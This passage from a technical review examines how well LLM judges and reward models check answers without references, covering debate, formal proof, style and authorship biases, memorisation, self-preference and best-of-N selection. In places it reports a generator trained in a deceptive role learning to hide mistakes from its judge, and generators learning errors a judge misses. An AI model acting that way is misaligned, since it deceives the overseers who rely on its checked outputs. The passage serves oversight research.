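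Adding new information to an explanation helped. For mathematics, Zhu and colleagues compared the solution with other solutions to the same problem and rewrote the explanation to highlight inconsistencies. For factual questions, they added the results of an outside fact-check. Rewriting the explanation in a clearer style did not help, and neither did adding expressions of confidence that matched the model's accuracy.

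Another approach is to train the generator to write solutions that a judge can check. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They trained a small judge to predict whether solutions were correct. They then rewarded the generator for solutions the judge accepted, which had to be correct when it played an honest role and incorrect when it played a deceptive one. They retrained the judge on the new solutions and repeated the process. People with limited time became better at judging the honest solutions but worse at judging the deceptive ones. The honest generator solved fewer problems than one trained for correctness alone.

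The method makes correct work easier to check if the generator has no incentive to deceive, but it can teach a generator with that incentive to hide its mistakes better.

### Debate

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a weaker judge decides between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), reasoning that a debater can direct the judge to the one step that matters. Suppose one debater says a chessboard has 204 squares and the other says 196. The judge asks each debater how many squares there are of each size. The two lists differ only for squares three units wide, where one has 36 and the other 28. The judge can settle the debate by counting those squares, without finding the total.

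In theory, a judge with polynomial time who hears a single unopposed expert can settle the questions in NP, for which a "yes" has quickly checkable evidence. If the same judge hears two perfect debaters instead, it can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Researchers believe PSPACE is much larger than NP. The proof assumes that an honest debater can always find the flaw in a false argument and that the judge assesses the final step correctly, but neither is guaranteed with real models.

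*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), the best-known positive experiment, used questions about stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not. Debate raised the accuracy of model judges from 48% to 76% and of human judges from 60% to 88%. Much of this benefit could come from the passages that debaters quoted.

Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024). Debate again beat direct judging when only the debaters could read the source text. Results were mixed on mathematics, coding and logic, the tasks where a judge most needs help with problems it cannot solve. On these tasks, the judge saw the same question as the debaters but was a weaker model.

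### Formal proof

A proof assistant such as Lean lets a judge verify a proof without understanding it. Someone writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and Lean checks that every step follows from the axioms and definitions by fixed rules. It doesn't matter who wrote the proof or how persuasive it is. If Lean has no bugs and the author has added no extra assumptions, an accepted proof guarantees that the formal statement is true.

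A proof that Lean accepts does not guarantee that the formal statement matches the original question. The Jeff and Brad problem should be translated as "if $j = 4b$ and $j + b = 100$, then $j = 80$," where $j$ and $b$ are the dollars Jeff and Brad get. If the translator reverses the first condition and writes $b = 4j$, Lean will accept a proof that Jeff gets 20 dollars. A subtler mistake can make a proof worthless. If the translator requires whole numbers and types 99 instead of 100, no values satisfy both conditions. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean will accept a proof that Jeff gets 80 dollars and also a proof that he gets 7.

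A person or a judge therefore still has to compare the formal statement, and any new definitions it uses, with the question. This is usually much less work than checking the proof, because a statement of a few lines can have a proof hundreds of pages long. But it is still reference-free judging, and the judge can get it wrong.

A rejection is also weaker evidence than an acceptance, because the original argument may be sound even if the translation has an error or skips a step that Lean requires. Saad-Falcon and colleagues describe Lean as a perfect verifier where it applies, but point out that it cannot process every mathematical proof. Most exam questions and many programming tasks come with no formal statement.

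### A few true labels

A tester who needs only a model's average accuracy, not which responses are right, can combine a judge with a small number of true labels. The judge's verdicts alone can be badly misleading. Suppose a judge answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and marks other models by comparing their answers with its own. Models A and B both get the same 80% right, but A also gets another 5% right and B another 10%. The judge marks every improvement on its own answers as an error, so A scores 95% and B, the better model, scores 90%.

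A tester can correct this bias with true labels. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of 10,000 responses. Experts then check 200 other responses. The judge accepts 82% of those, but only 76% are correct, so its acceptance rate is six points too high. Subtracting six points gives an estimate that 74% of the 10,000 responses are correct. The correction is right on average, but it is imprecise because it comes from only 200 responses.

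Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, worked out how many labels a judge can save in this way. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. However many verdicts the judge gives, the best unbiased estimate is only as precise as one from

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

times as many true labels. They prove that if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model's answers, then $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5. The factor is then at most 2, so 200 labels plus the judge are worth no more than 400 labels alone.

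The limit is low because an accurate model makes few mistakes, and the judge's mistakes obscure them. If a model is right 90% of the time, and a judge accepts 90% of correct responses and rejects 90% of incorrect ones, the judge rejects 18% of all responses, and only half of those are wrong. In this example, the factor is about 1.6.

High agreement with the true labels does not guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of labels needed. A judge that accepts 90% of this model's responses at random would agree with the labels 82% of the time and get the average exactly right. But its verdicts would save no labels, because they are unrelated to which responses are correct, and the tester could not know the average was right without checking.

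Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, by using the judge's own answer as the answer key, so judging consisted only of re-solving the question. With GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B as judges, the factor stayed below 2, and often well below, except when the stronger judges graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It also stayed below 2 when GPT-4 compared chat responses on MT-Bench.

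If judging is easier than solving, the judge may make fewer mistakes than the evaluated model, and the theorem then does not apply. For the correction method described above, Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could reduce the number of labels needed by up to three-quarters. Running code or checking a formal proof might make a judge that accurate, even when the evaluated model is the better solver. A judge that only re-solves the questions will usually stay within the theorem's factor-of-two limit.

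## Explanations to exclude before trusting a high accuracy

A reward model can agree with the reference answers without checking any of the work. If the correct responses in a test tend to be longer, it can score well by preferring longer ones. This possibility makes several of Tan and colleagues' scores hard to interpret. The strongest model reached 97% on the reasoning part of RewardBench, but the best reward model scored 64% on JudgeBench. That reward model was right on 84% of JudgeBench's mathematics pairs and 50% of its coding pairs, no better than guessing. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model, scored 62.3%, while Llama-3.1-8B, the language model it was built on, scored 40.9% as a judge.

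### A reward model and its base model

Tan and colleagues conclude from the reward model's 21-point lead over Llama that developers can train a specialised verifier from a weak model to judge a stronger one. But part of that lead may come from the scoring, because JudgeBench requires a judge to be right with the two responses shown in both orders, while a reward model has to be right only once.

Leaving ties aside, Llama's accuracy over single trials could be anywhere from 41%, if its verdict never changed with the order, to 70%, if its verdict changed on every pair it failed. To match the reward model's 62.3%, Llama would have to change its verdict on 43% of the pairs.

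That is plausible for a small model. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) swapped the order of 1,120 pairs of answers to other questions. An earlier 8-billion-parameter Llama gave inconsistent verdicts on 76.2% of them, Qwen3-4B on 44.4% and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite on 25.3%. The scoring rule could therefore account for the reward model's whole lead. Publishing Llama's accuracy over single trials would show whether it does.

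The same rule applies to mathematics and code, so it cannot explain the gap between them. The best reward model got 47 of 56 mathematics pairs right and 21 of 42 coding pairs, a difference too large to be chance. One possible cause is the model's training. *AceMath* (2024), which introduced the AceMath reward models, reports that mathematics makes up half of the training data for Skywork's reward models. That training could have taught the model to check mathematics, or only to recognise what correct solutions usually look like.

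### Style, length and authorship

*RRM* (2024), a paper on making reward models more robust, points out that a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens if the preferred response is the longer one in 80% of pairs. A model can also score well by relying on any other feature that tends to accompany correct responses.

In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, a person wrote each correct solution and GPT-4 wrote each incorrect one. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, argue that this makes the two kinds of solution look different. People often skip steps, so their solutions tend to be shorter and less detailed. A reward model could therefore pick the correct solution based on signs of human writing, without checking the mathematics.

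Their own benchmark, RewardMATH, has GPT-4 rewrite each correct solution and sets it against nine incorrect ones written by a range of models. A reward model gets credit only if it scores the correct solution above all nine. *AceMath* compares results on the two benchmarks, which both use problems from MATH500:

| Model | RewardBench mathematics (guessing: 50%) | RewardMATH (guessing: 10%) |
|---|---|---|
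| ArmoRM, 8 billion parameters | 98.7% | 20.5% |
| Skywork-Reward, 8 billion | 96.9% | 22.2% |
| InternLM2 reward model, 7 billion | 94.9% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM, 72 billion | 96.0% | 68.5% |
| AceMath-72B-RM | 97.1% | 68.9% |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, 7 billion | 78.5% | 51.3% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 72.5% | 26.0% |

Having to beat nine wrong solutions instead of one explains only part of the drop. The Skywork-Reward model failed on 78% of the RewardMATH problems, meaning it lost at least one of the nine comparisons on each of them. Even if it lost only one each time, its pairwise accuracy would be 91%. If its scores follow the bell curves described earlier, it would be about 66%. Both figures are well below the 97% it reached on RewardBench.

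The ranking of the models changes too. ArmoRM beats Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, a process reward model, by 20 points on RewardBench but loses to it by 31 on RewardMATH. *AceMath* suggests that the process reward model does poorly on RewardBench because human-written solutions lack the reasoning steps it relies on. A difference in who wrote the solutions can therefore lower a reward model's accuracy as well as raise it.

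Labelling errors are another reason to doubt the highest scores. Kim, Kang and colleagues cite findings that about 20% of the annotations in PRM800K, the source of RewardBench's mathematics pairs, are wrong. If the same share of the "incorrect" solutions were actually correct, a judge that looked only at correctness would have to guess on those pairs and could be expected to score at most about 90%. A score of 97% would then suggest that the judge was using something besides correctness. However, the share of mislabelled pairs could be much smaller than the share of mislabelled annotations.

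RewardMATH only partly removes authorship as a clue to correctness, because GPT-4 rewrote every correct solution while 14 different models supplied the incorrect ones. A reward model that recognises GPT-4's style can use it to help identify the correct solution.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) controls style more closely. For each mathematics and code problem, it uses one correct and one incorrect response chosen from several GPT-4o samples. GPT-4o then produced two more versions of each response, one with the Markdown formatting (such as headings and bold type) removed and one summarising that plain text. Within each style, the correct and incorrect mathematics responses differ in average length by less than 1%.

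Each problem now gives nine comparisons. In three of them the two responses have the same style, which Liu and colleagues call Normal. In the three Easy comparisons the correct response has the more elaborate style, and in the three Hard ones the incorrect response does. A reward model that ignored style would score about the same on all three. These are some of the results, averaged over chat, mathematics, code and safety:

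| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, 8 billion parameters | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| BTRM, 7 billion | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% |
| SOLAR, 10.7 billion | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

If the Skywork model's scores follow bell curves, these figures imply that a more elaborate style raises a response's score by about as much as being correct does. The effect was worse in mathematics and code, where answers are easiest to check. On the Hard comparisons, the model preferred the correct response only 28.4% of the time in mathematics and 30.7% in code.

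SOLAR has the opposite bias and does best when the correct response is the plainer one. Its Hard score is the highest in the table, but its Normal score is lower than the other three models' scores. A high Hard score alone therefore doesn't show that a reward model ignores style.

In an example from Liu and colleagues, a correct response says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes it wrong but lowers one reward model's score only from 4.48 to 4.47. Adding a closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong response raises its score to 4.66.

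The Hard comparisons probably exaggerate the effect of style in mathematics. A summary can leave out steps that a reward model needs to check, so the model might reasonably score a correct summary below a detailed wrong solution. Removing the formatting also shortened the average mathematics response from 720 tokens to 500, so the two versions differ by more than a few headings. The Normal comparisons avoid both problems.

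Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model scored 27 points higher in mathematics than in code on JudgeBench (76.8% against 50.0%), but only 6 points higher on RM-Bench (60.6% against 54.5%). InternLM2's 7-billion-parameter model had almost the same gap on both benchmarks, with 71.4% in mathematics and about 50% in code. Style may therefore explain much of the gap for Skywork's model but little of it for InternLM2's.

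Scoring correctness and style separately does not necessarily help a reward model distinguish right responses from wrong ones. Nemotron-340B-Reward gives separate scores for correctness and verbosity, but its correctness scores for right and wrong responses overlapped heavily in mathematics and code.

### Training on the test material

A reward model may also have been trained on a benchmark's problems. It might have memorized that a particular solution was correct, or memorized the final answer and accept any solution that reaches it. Either would give high accuracy on those problems without helping on new ones. Tan and colleagues suspected that this explained the 97% accuracy on RewardBench, but they did not test it.

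The drop in accuracy from RewardBench to RewardMATH does not show whether the cause was memorization or a preference for human writing. Memorized final answers should have helped on both benchmarks, because the problems come from the same collection. But the human-written solutions in RewardBench probably come from that collection too, so a reward model could have been trained on them. GPT-4's rewrites in RewardMATH would not match the memorized text, so memorizing the solutions would produce the same drop as a preference for human writing.

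A tester could check whether authorship or memory explains the high accuracy by writing new problems and again pairing human-written correct solutions with machine-written incorrect ones. If accuracy stays near 97%, authorship is probably the cause, since the model could not have been trained on the new solutions. If accuracy falls to the level of RewardMATH, memory is the better explanation, as long as the new problems are no harder.

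JudgeBench is partly a test of this kind, because its reasoning and mathematics questions come from LiveBench, which adds new questions every month, and its programming problems come from LiveCodeBench, which is designed to avoid contamination. Reward models score lower on JudgeBench than on RewardBench, perhaps because they remembered parts of RewardBench, but JudgeBench is also harder, which could explain the gap too. The JudgeBench pairs have been public since 2024, so newer models could have trained on them.

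A tester can match old and new problems for difficulty using ratings based on how many human contestants solved each one. Matching them by how often a generator solves them is less reliable, because the generator may have memorised the old problems too. The old problems would then look easier than they are, and the tester would match them with new problems that are truly easy.

Rewording the inputs is an easier control. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) rewrote the inputs to reward models in ways that should preserve their meaning, or at least the ranking of the responses. Top reward models on RewardBench were all brittle under small changes of this kind. Memorising the text would cause this, but so would relying on its style. Language models did some of the rewriting. The results looked reasonable in small manual checks, but a paraphrase can occasionally change the meaning,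 so a tester should run the checker again on the rewritten responses.

Memorised answers can also make a judge look like a better solver than it is. This matters when a tester wants to know whether the judge can verify problems beyond its ability. Chen and colleagues, who modelled judging as re-solving, rearrange their formula to estimate solving accuracy from the judge's AUC:

$$\hat{c} = \frac{(k-1)(2\,\text{AUC}-1)+1}{k}$$

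On four-option questions, an AUC of 0.70 gives an estimated accuracy of 55%. If the same judge answers 80% of those questions correctly when asked directly, it may have memorised some of the answers, or it may share mistakes with the generator, which lowers the estimate. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend also measuring how often the judge solves similar but less widely published questions. If that figure is also near 55%, memorisation becomes the more likely explanation for the 80%.

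### Ignoring the question

A reward model that checks an answer should need the question. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested this by deleting the question, changing its numbers, or replacing it with the question from another problem. They also deleted the first half of the solution, the second half, or everything except the final answer.

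Deleting the question generally changed the scores least, and it left the ranking of the solutions closest to the original. Of the deletions, keeping only the final answer changed the scores most. Changing the numbers in the question also had a large effect, especially on GSM8K's school problems.

The researchers then used the reward models for best-of-N selection. The table shows the share of problems for which the selected solution was correct, averaged over four sets of mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B generated the solutions for the first two rows (N = 16), and the much weaker Llama-3.2-1B generated them for the other two (N = 8).

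| Reward model | No selection | Normal question | No question | Question from another problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork process reward model, 1.5 billion parameters | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% |
| Skywork process reward model, 7 billion | 64.4% | 67.4% | 67.2% | 64.7% |
| Llama outcome reward model, 8 billion | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |
| Llama process reward model, 8 billion | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |

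Selection with the smaller Skywork model added 2.1 points, and removing the question reduced that gain by 0.4 points. Xu and colleagues emphasise how small this loss is, but it is about a fifth of the gain. Across the four reward models, between 71% and 93% of the gain remained without the question.

They conclude that reward models assess whether a solution is coherent, and that the question matters little. The first claim is better supported than the second, since a solution often repeats most of the question. A reader can find the mistake in "Jeff gets 4x. Together that is 5x = 100, so x = 25" without seeing the problem, and finding it this way is still real checking.

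The other changes to the question show that the reward models do use it when it is included. When given a question from another problem, three of the four did about as well as no selection or worse. This is expected if they use the question, because none of the solutions answers the substituted one, so there is no good reason to score any of them above the rest. Changing the numbers in the question also makes most solutions wrong, so their scores should change.

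A reward model that doesn't use the question cannot catch a sound solution to a different problem. Suppose a solver misreads the Jeff and Brad problem and gives Jeff three times as much as Brad. Then 4x = 100, x = 25, and Jeff gets 75 dollars. Every step follows from the one before, but the answer is wrong. A tester can change one detail in a question, collect correct solutions to the changed version, and pair them with correct solutions to the original. A reward model that judges only coherence will score about 50% on these pairs.

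### Reading difficulty instead of the answer

A judge that accepts or rejects single responses can look accurate by recognising which questions are easy. Suppose it never reads the responses and gives the same score to every response to a question:

| Question | Correct responses | Incorrect responses | Score given to every response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Hard | 2 | 8 | 0.3 |

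Pooling the two questions gives 100 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect response. The correct response scores higher in 64 pairs, ties in 32 and scores lower in 4, so the pooled AUC is 0.80. If the tester compares only responses to the same question, every pair is a tie and the AUC is 0.50.

Pooling can also inflate the AUC of a judge that does read the responses. Chen and colleagues derive the effect for a judge that re-solves each question. Let $p$ be the generator's accuracy on a question and $c$ the judge's solving accuracy on it. Pooling then changes the AUC by

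$$\frac{1}{2}\,\text{Cov}(p,c)\left(\frac{1}{\bar p} - \frac{1}{(k-1)(1-\bar p)}\right)$$

Here $\bar p$ is the generator's average accuracy, $k$ is the number of possible answers, and the covariance is positive when the generator and the judge find the same questions easy. Suppose both solve half the questions 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. The covariance is then 0.09, and the second fraction disappears for free-text answers, so pooling raises the judge's AUC by 0.09, from 0.75 within questions to 0.84. That increase is close to the 0.12 difference between Claude Sonnet's two AUCs on factual questions.

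The inflation can turn negative when the generator is very accurate and there are few possible answers. With four options, this happens once the generator is right more than 75% of the time.

Comparing only responses to the same question removes the effect of question difficulty, because anything that raises all the scores for one question by the same amount cancels out. Pairwise benchmarks such as RewardBench and JudgeBench already do this, so difficulty cannot explain their results.

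The pooled AUC is still useful to a developer who applies one cut-off to many different questions, because rejecting responses to hard questions reduces the number of wrong answers that users see. But a judge can do this without being able to check an answer, so a tester should report both figures.

### Preferring its own answers

A judge may favour responses from its own model, which is a mistake only when the other response is right. Suppose each pair has one response from the judge's model and one from another model, and the judge's model gave the correct response in 70% of the pairs. A perfect judge would choose its own model's response 70% of the time, but a judge that always chose it would also score 70% without checking anything.

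Splitting the pairs by whether the judge's own model is right reveals a bias toward that model, which overall accuracy and the share of verdicts favoring it both hide. A judge that always chooses its own model's answer is correct on every pair where that answer is right and wrong on all the others, so the pairs where its own model is wrong measure the harm. Other judges of similar ability should assess the same pairs, because those questions may simply be harder.

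The judges that Krumdick and colleagues tested were too lenient with their own responses. They may have favored those responses because they had written them, or they may have re-solved each problem, repeated their earlier mistakes, and chosen the responses that agreed.

Two tests would help separate the causes. In the first, another model rewrites the judge's own response but keeps its steps and answer. If the judge then stops preferring it, the judge was probably responding to the writing. The second test uses responses from other models that reach the same wrong answer. If the judge accepts those as often as its own, shared mistakes are the better explanation. Longer reasoning or a better solver might reduce shared mistakes, but hiding the author's style would not.

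Claude-3.5-Sonnet scored only 44.8% on the pairs that Tan and colleagues built from its responses. Self-preference cannot explain this low score, because Claude-3.5-Sonnet wrote both responses in each pair.

### Checks to run, in order

The early checks below are cheap and can invalidate the later ones, so the order matters.

1. **Confirm what the judge receives.** Chen and colleagues first gave their judge a bare option letter without the option's text, and its scores were no better than chance for that reason alone. A tester should read some complete prompts, and count ties and missing verdicts before interpreting any accuracy.

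2. **Swap the order and repeat.** Report accuracy over single trials as well as the share of pairs on which the judge is right in both orders. Feng and colleagues also look for circular preferences, where a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Neither test needs correct labels, and across 13 models their consistency measures correlated strongly with performance on RewardBench 2. But a judge that always chooses the longer response is perfectly consistent, so this check can only expose a bad judge.

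3. **Score some simple rules on the same test.** These should include choosing the longer response, the shorter one, the one with more formatting and the one from the judge's own model. If a rule comes close to the judge's accuracy, the test cannot show that the judge does anything more sophisticated.

4. **Match the style.** Have one model rewrite both responses in the same format and at similar length, then check that their final answers have not changed. Accuracy on the rewritten pairs is a better estimate of how well the judge recognises correctness. Rewriting in several styles, as Liu and colleagues did, also shows how strong the bias is.

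5. **Delete the question, then change it.** High accuracy without the question may come from real errors that are visible in the solution. The more informative test uses sound solutions to a slightly different question, which the judge should reject.

6. **Compare responses within each question.** If the judge accepts or rejects single responses, report this AUC beside the pooled one. Calculate the margin of error by resampling whole questions, because responses to the same question are not independent.

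7. **Change the generator.** Use several models, including some from other companies, and report pairs that involve the judge's own model separately. Split those pairs by whether its response was right.

8. **Use new problems.** They should postdate the training of both the judge and the generator, and match the old problems in difficulty. This check comes last because new problems are expensive, and the tester will want to apply the earlier controls to them as well.

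Each check needs enough responses of its own. At an accuracy of 75% on 400 independent pairs, the margin of error is about plus or minus four points. JudgeBench's coding part has only 42 pairs, so at an accuracy of 50% the margin is about 15 points, which is too wide to detect most of the effects described here.

A judge could pass every check by solving each problem itself and comparing answers, so passing does not show that it can verify what it cannot solve. The checks also do not cover clues the tester did not think of. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that there are always more ways to transform an input than they tried.

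The responses in these tests also come from generators that were not trained to exploit the judge. A generator trained to score well with the judge can learn to produce errors that the judge misses, even if such errors were too rare to appear in the test.

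## What benchmark accuracy predicts about use

A benchmark score means different things for choosing among sampled answers and for training another model. If a judge accepts 90% of correct responses and rejects 80% of incorrect ones, most of the answers it accepts will be wrong on problems that the generator rarely solves. Training with the same judge could still improve a model's ability to solve those problems.

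### How many accepted answers are correct

Let $p$ be the share of the generator's responses that are correct, and write TPR and TNR for the judge's true positive and true negative rates. Its precision, the share of accepted responses that are correct, is then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \cdot \text{TPR}}{p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p)(1-\text{TNR})}$$

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct responses and rejects 80% of incorrect ones. If half of 1,000 responses are correct, it accepts 450 correct responses and 100 incorrect ones, so its precision (the share of accepted responses that are correct) is 82%. If only 50 of the 1,000 are correct, it accepts 45 correct responses and 190 incorrect ones, and its precision is 19%.

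The judge's acceptance multiplies the odds that a response is correct by TPR/(1 − TNR), which is 4.5 here. If 5% of responses are correct, the odds start at 1 to 19, so the ratio would have to be 19 for half of the accepted responses to be correct. At the same TPR, the judge could accept no more than 4.7% of incorrect responses to reach that ratio, and it now accepts 20%.

A benchmark with equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses would show the 82%. Zhou and colleagues found that judges also reject more of the correct responses to hard problems, so the true figure for those problems may be below 19%.

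### Sampling until an answer passes

If the judge rejects a response, a developer can sample another one. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for drawing $N$ responses and submitting a random one of those the judge accepts. If the judge accepts a share $s$ of the responses to a problem, and the samples are independent, the chance of submitting a correct answer is

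$$S_N = \text{precision} \times \left(1 - (1-s)^N\right)$$

More samples make it likelier that something passes, but they leave the precision unchanged. Here is the result for a problem that the generator solves 5% of the time:

| Samples | Perfect judge | Judge with rates of 0.9 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 18% |
| 100 | 99% | 19% |

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) demonstrated this ceiling with code. The researchers took programs that passed the tests in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, and ran them against a much larger set of tests. The programs written by weaker models failed the larger set more often. For many of these models, programs that passed the original tests were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of samples would have let these models match GPT-4o's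 accuracy.

They also subtracted a penalty for every faulty program that passed. When the penalty was four times the value of a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined. Easy tasks produce a passing program within a few attempts, and programs that pass on the remaining tasks are more likely to be faulty.

Iyengar's later analysis of 17 models measured the share of *wrong* programs that pass the tests, while Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of *passing* programs that are wrong. Their results can both be true despite the apparent conflict. In Iyengar's analysis, the tests let through 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. If the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 87%, about 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with only 4% of the strong model's,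 because the strong model writes far fewer wrong programs.

Reward models had a similar problem with stronger generators. At a fixed cut-off, 16 of 19 reward models accepted more of the wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama than from an 8-billion-parameter one. The difference disappeared when Iyengar reset the cut-off for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed. A developer who changes the generator should therefore reset the cut-off.

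### When to be strict

Precision sets the limit for a large number of samples. With one sample, the chance of submitting a correct answer is $p$ × TPR, so every correct response that the judge rejects is a loss. AceMath-7B-RM, the reward model that accepts 60.8% of correct responses and 2.0% of incorrect ones, has the same balanced accuracy as an imaginary judge with its two rates swapped. For a generator that is right 20% of the time, the formula gives:

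| Samples | AceMath-7B-RM | Judge with the rates swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 20% |
| 2 | 23% | 29% |
| 4 | 39% | 36% |
| 16 | 80% | 38% |

The lenient judge is better for one or two samples, and the strict one is far better for 16. Iyengar found the same pattern with a judge of code changes on SWE-bench Verified. When an agent made one attempt at each problem, discarding attempts that scored below 0.5 lowered the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%. Iyengar's method for planning such choices used no cut-off for one attempt, a lenient one for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

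Real problems also vary in difficulty, and pooling them gives a misleading precision. Suppose the generator solves half the problems 50% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, and on both halves the judge accepts 90% of correct responses and rejects 80% of incorrect ones. Then 63% of all accepted responses are correct. But only one answer is submitted per problem, so with many samples the success rate is the average of the precision on each half, 82% and 19%, or about 50%. The pooled figure is too high because most of the accepted responses come from the easy problems.

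Pooling judge accuracies over all questions led to an overestimate of how much extra verdicts would help. Iyengar compared one verdict per response with a majority of nine, drawing each verdict at random from eight judges. On science questions from GPQA, nine verdicts raised the success rate with 64 samples by 4.8 points. The forecast from pooled accuracies was 10.0 points, while a calculation that kept each question's own rates predicted 4.6.

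Using nine verdicts made almost no difference on MATH-500. For a third of the wrong answers, at least six of the eight judges accepted the answer as correct, so a majority vote did too.

### Taking the highest score

A rare reward model error can do great damage in best-of-N selection, because picking the highest-scoring of many responses favors those the model overrates most.

Suppose a generator is right 5% of the time, and a reward model scores every correct response above 99.9% of incorrect ones. The remaining 0.1% of incorrect responses have some feature that earns them the highest scores of all. Pairwise accuracy and AUC are both 99.9%. The selected response is correct only if the sample contains a correct response and none with that feature:

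| Samples | Chance that the selected response is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 39% |
| 10,000 | Less than 0.01% |

A benchmark with a few incorrect responses per question would probably contain no response with the damaging feature. Iyengar shows that as the number of samples grows, accuracy approaches the share of correct responses among those with the very highest scores. *Checking the Checkers* cites a similar theoretical result, that tests with little sampling cannot predict where accuracy will level off. Frick and colleagues saw downturns on programming problems within 32 samples, which shows that this can happen with real reward models at ordinary sample sizes.

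The best method for choosing an answer also depends on the subject. Choosing the answer with the highest score from Weaver, a weighted combination of weak judges, gave 86–93% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for choosing among answers that the judges accepted. On GPQA, it gave about 43%, below the 46–49% from using a single verdict.

### Gains measured in selection

Zhou and colleagues measured how much a judge helps weaker and stronger generators. Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B each wrote 64 responses to 181 moderately easy math problems, and GPT-4o judged them without reference answers. The larger model's accuracy was 10.3 points higher across all responses, but only 2.5 points higher among those GPT-4o accepted.

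The weaker model gained more because GPT-4o caught more of its errors. But Zhou and colleagues chose a range of difficulty in which judging helps. Over whole subjects, the gap between most weak and strong models narrowed by 30–50%. They measured the average accuracy of the accepted responses, which is the accuracy expected from submitting one of them at random, so the result does not show how well GPT-4o would pick a single best response.

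Replacing Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o as the judge made little difference when the problems were very easy or very hard, or when the generator was strong. In those conditions, neither judge raised accuracy by more than about 10 points. A judge that far outperforms another on a benchmark of medium difficulty may therefore be little better in use.

JETTS, a 2025 benchmark, tests judges on three tasks: choosing among complete responses (reranking), scoring partial solutions so that the generator can continue the most promising ones (beam search), and writing criticism that the generator uses to revise its response. Zhou and colleagues cite JETTS for the finding that judges match outcome reward models at reranking. In beam search, however, judges did worse than process reward models, and their criticism did little to improve the responses. A judge that reranks well may therefore work poorly in search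 or revision.

Trying the intended procedure on a small labelled sample is more dependable. Iyengar labelled up to 32 responses per problem on half of each problem set, then used the formula to choose the generators, the number of samples and the amount of judging for the other half. In every setting, some version of the method came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight, while each fixed rule, such as always using the strongest generator, fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one setting. Reporting only the best version slightly overstates the method's performance. The method can work even when its forecasts are poor, because it only has to rank the options. On one set of mathematics problems, its largest forecast errors averaged 11 points, but its choices lost only half a point.

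### From benchmark scores to trained models

Frick and colleagues tested whether benchmark scores predict how good a model will be after training. They had nine reward models each score the same 16 responses by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the highest-scoring response was labeled preferred and another was labeled rejected. They then trained a copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, cast 12,190 votes on the trained models.

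Five of the nine trained models scored higher than the original Llama, and the other four scored slightly lower. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the outcome among these reward models. Accuracy on human preferences predicted it best, and Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 for their benchmark overall.

Among the tests of correctness, mathematics predicted the votes best. In the published scores, the correlation with the votes is about 0.75 for pairwise accuracy in mathematics, 0.6 for the average over all five correctness tests and 0.4 for programming. These figures are very uncertain because they come from only nine reward models. With that few, even a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95.

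A reward model's accuracy in its weakest category predicted the outcome of training better than its average accuracy did. Frick and colleagues suggest this is because a model in training can exploit a weakness in any one area.

The outcome here was people's votes on general conversation rather than correctness, and 7,000 of the 8,000 training prompts came from Chatbot Arena users. The training pairs were also fixed in advance, so Llama could not generate new responses during training that a reward model would overrate. This may be why the best-of-N scores, which are sensitive to such responses, predicted little.

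### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

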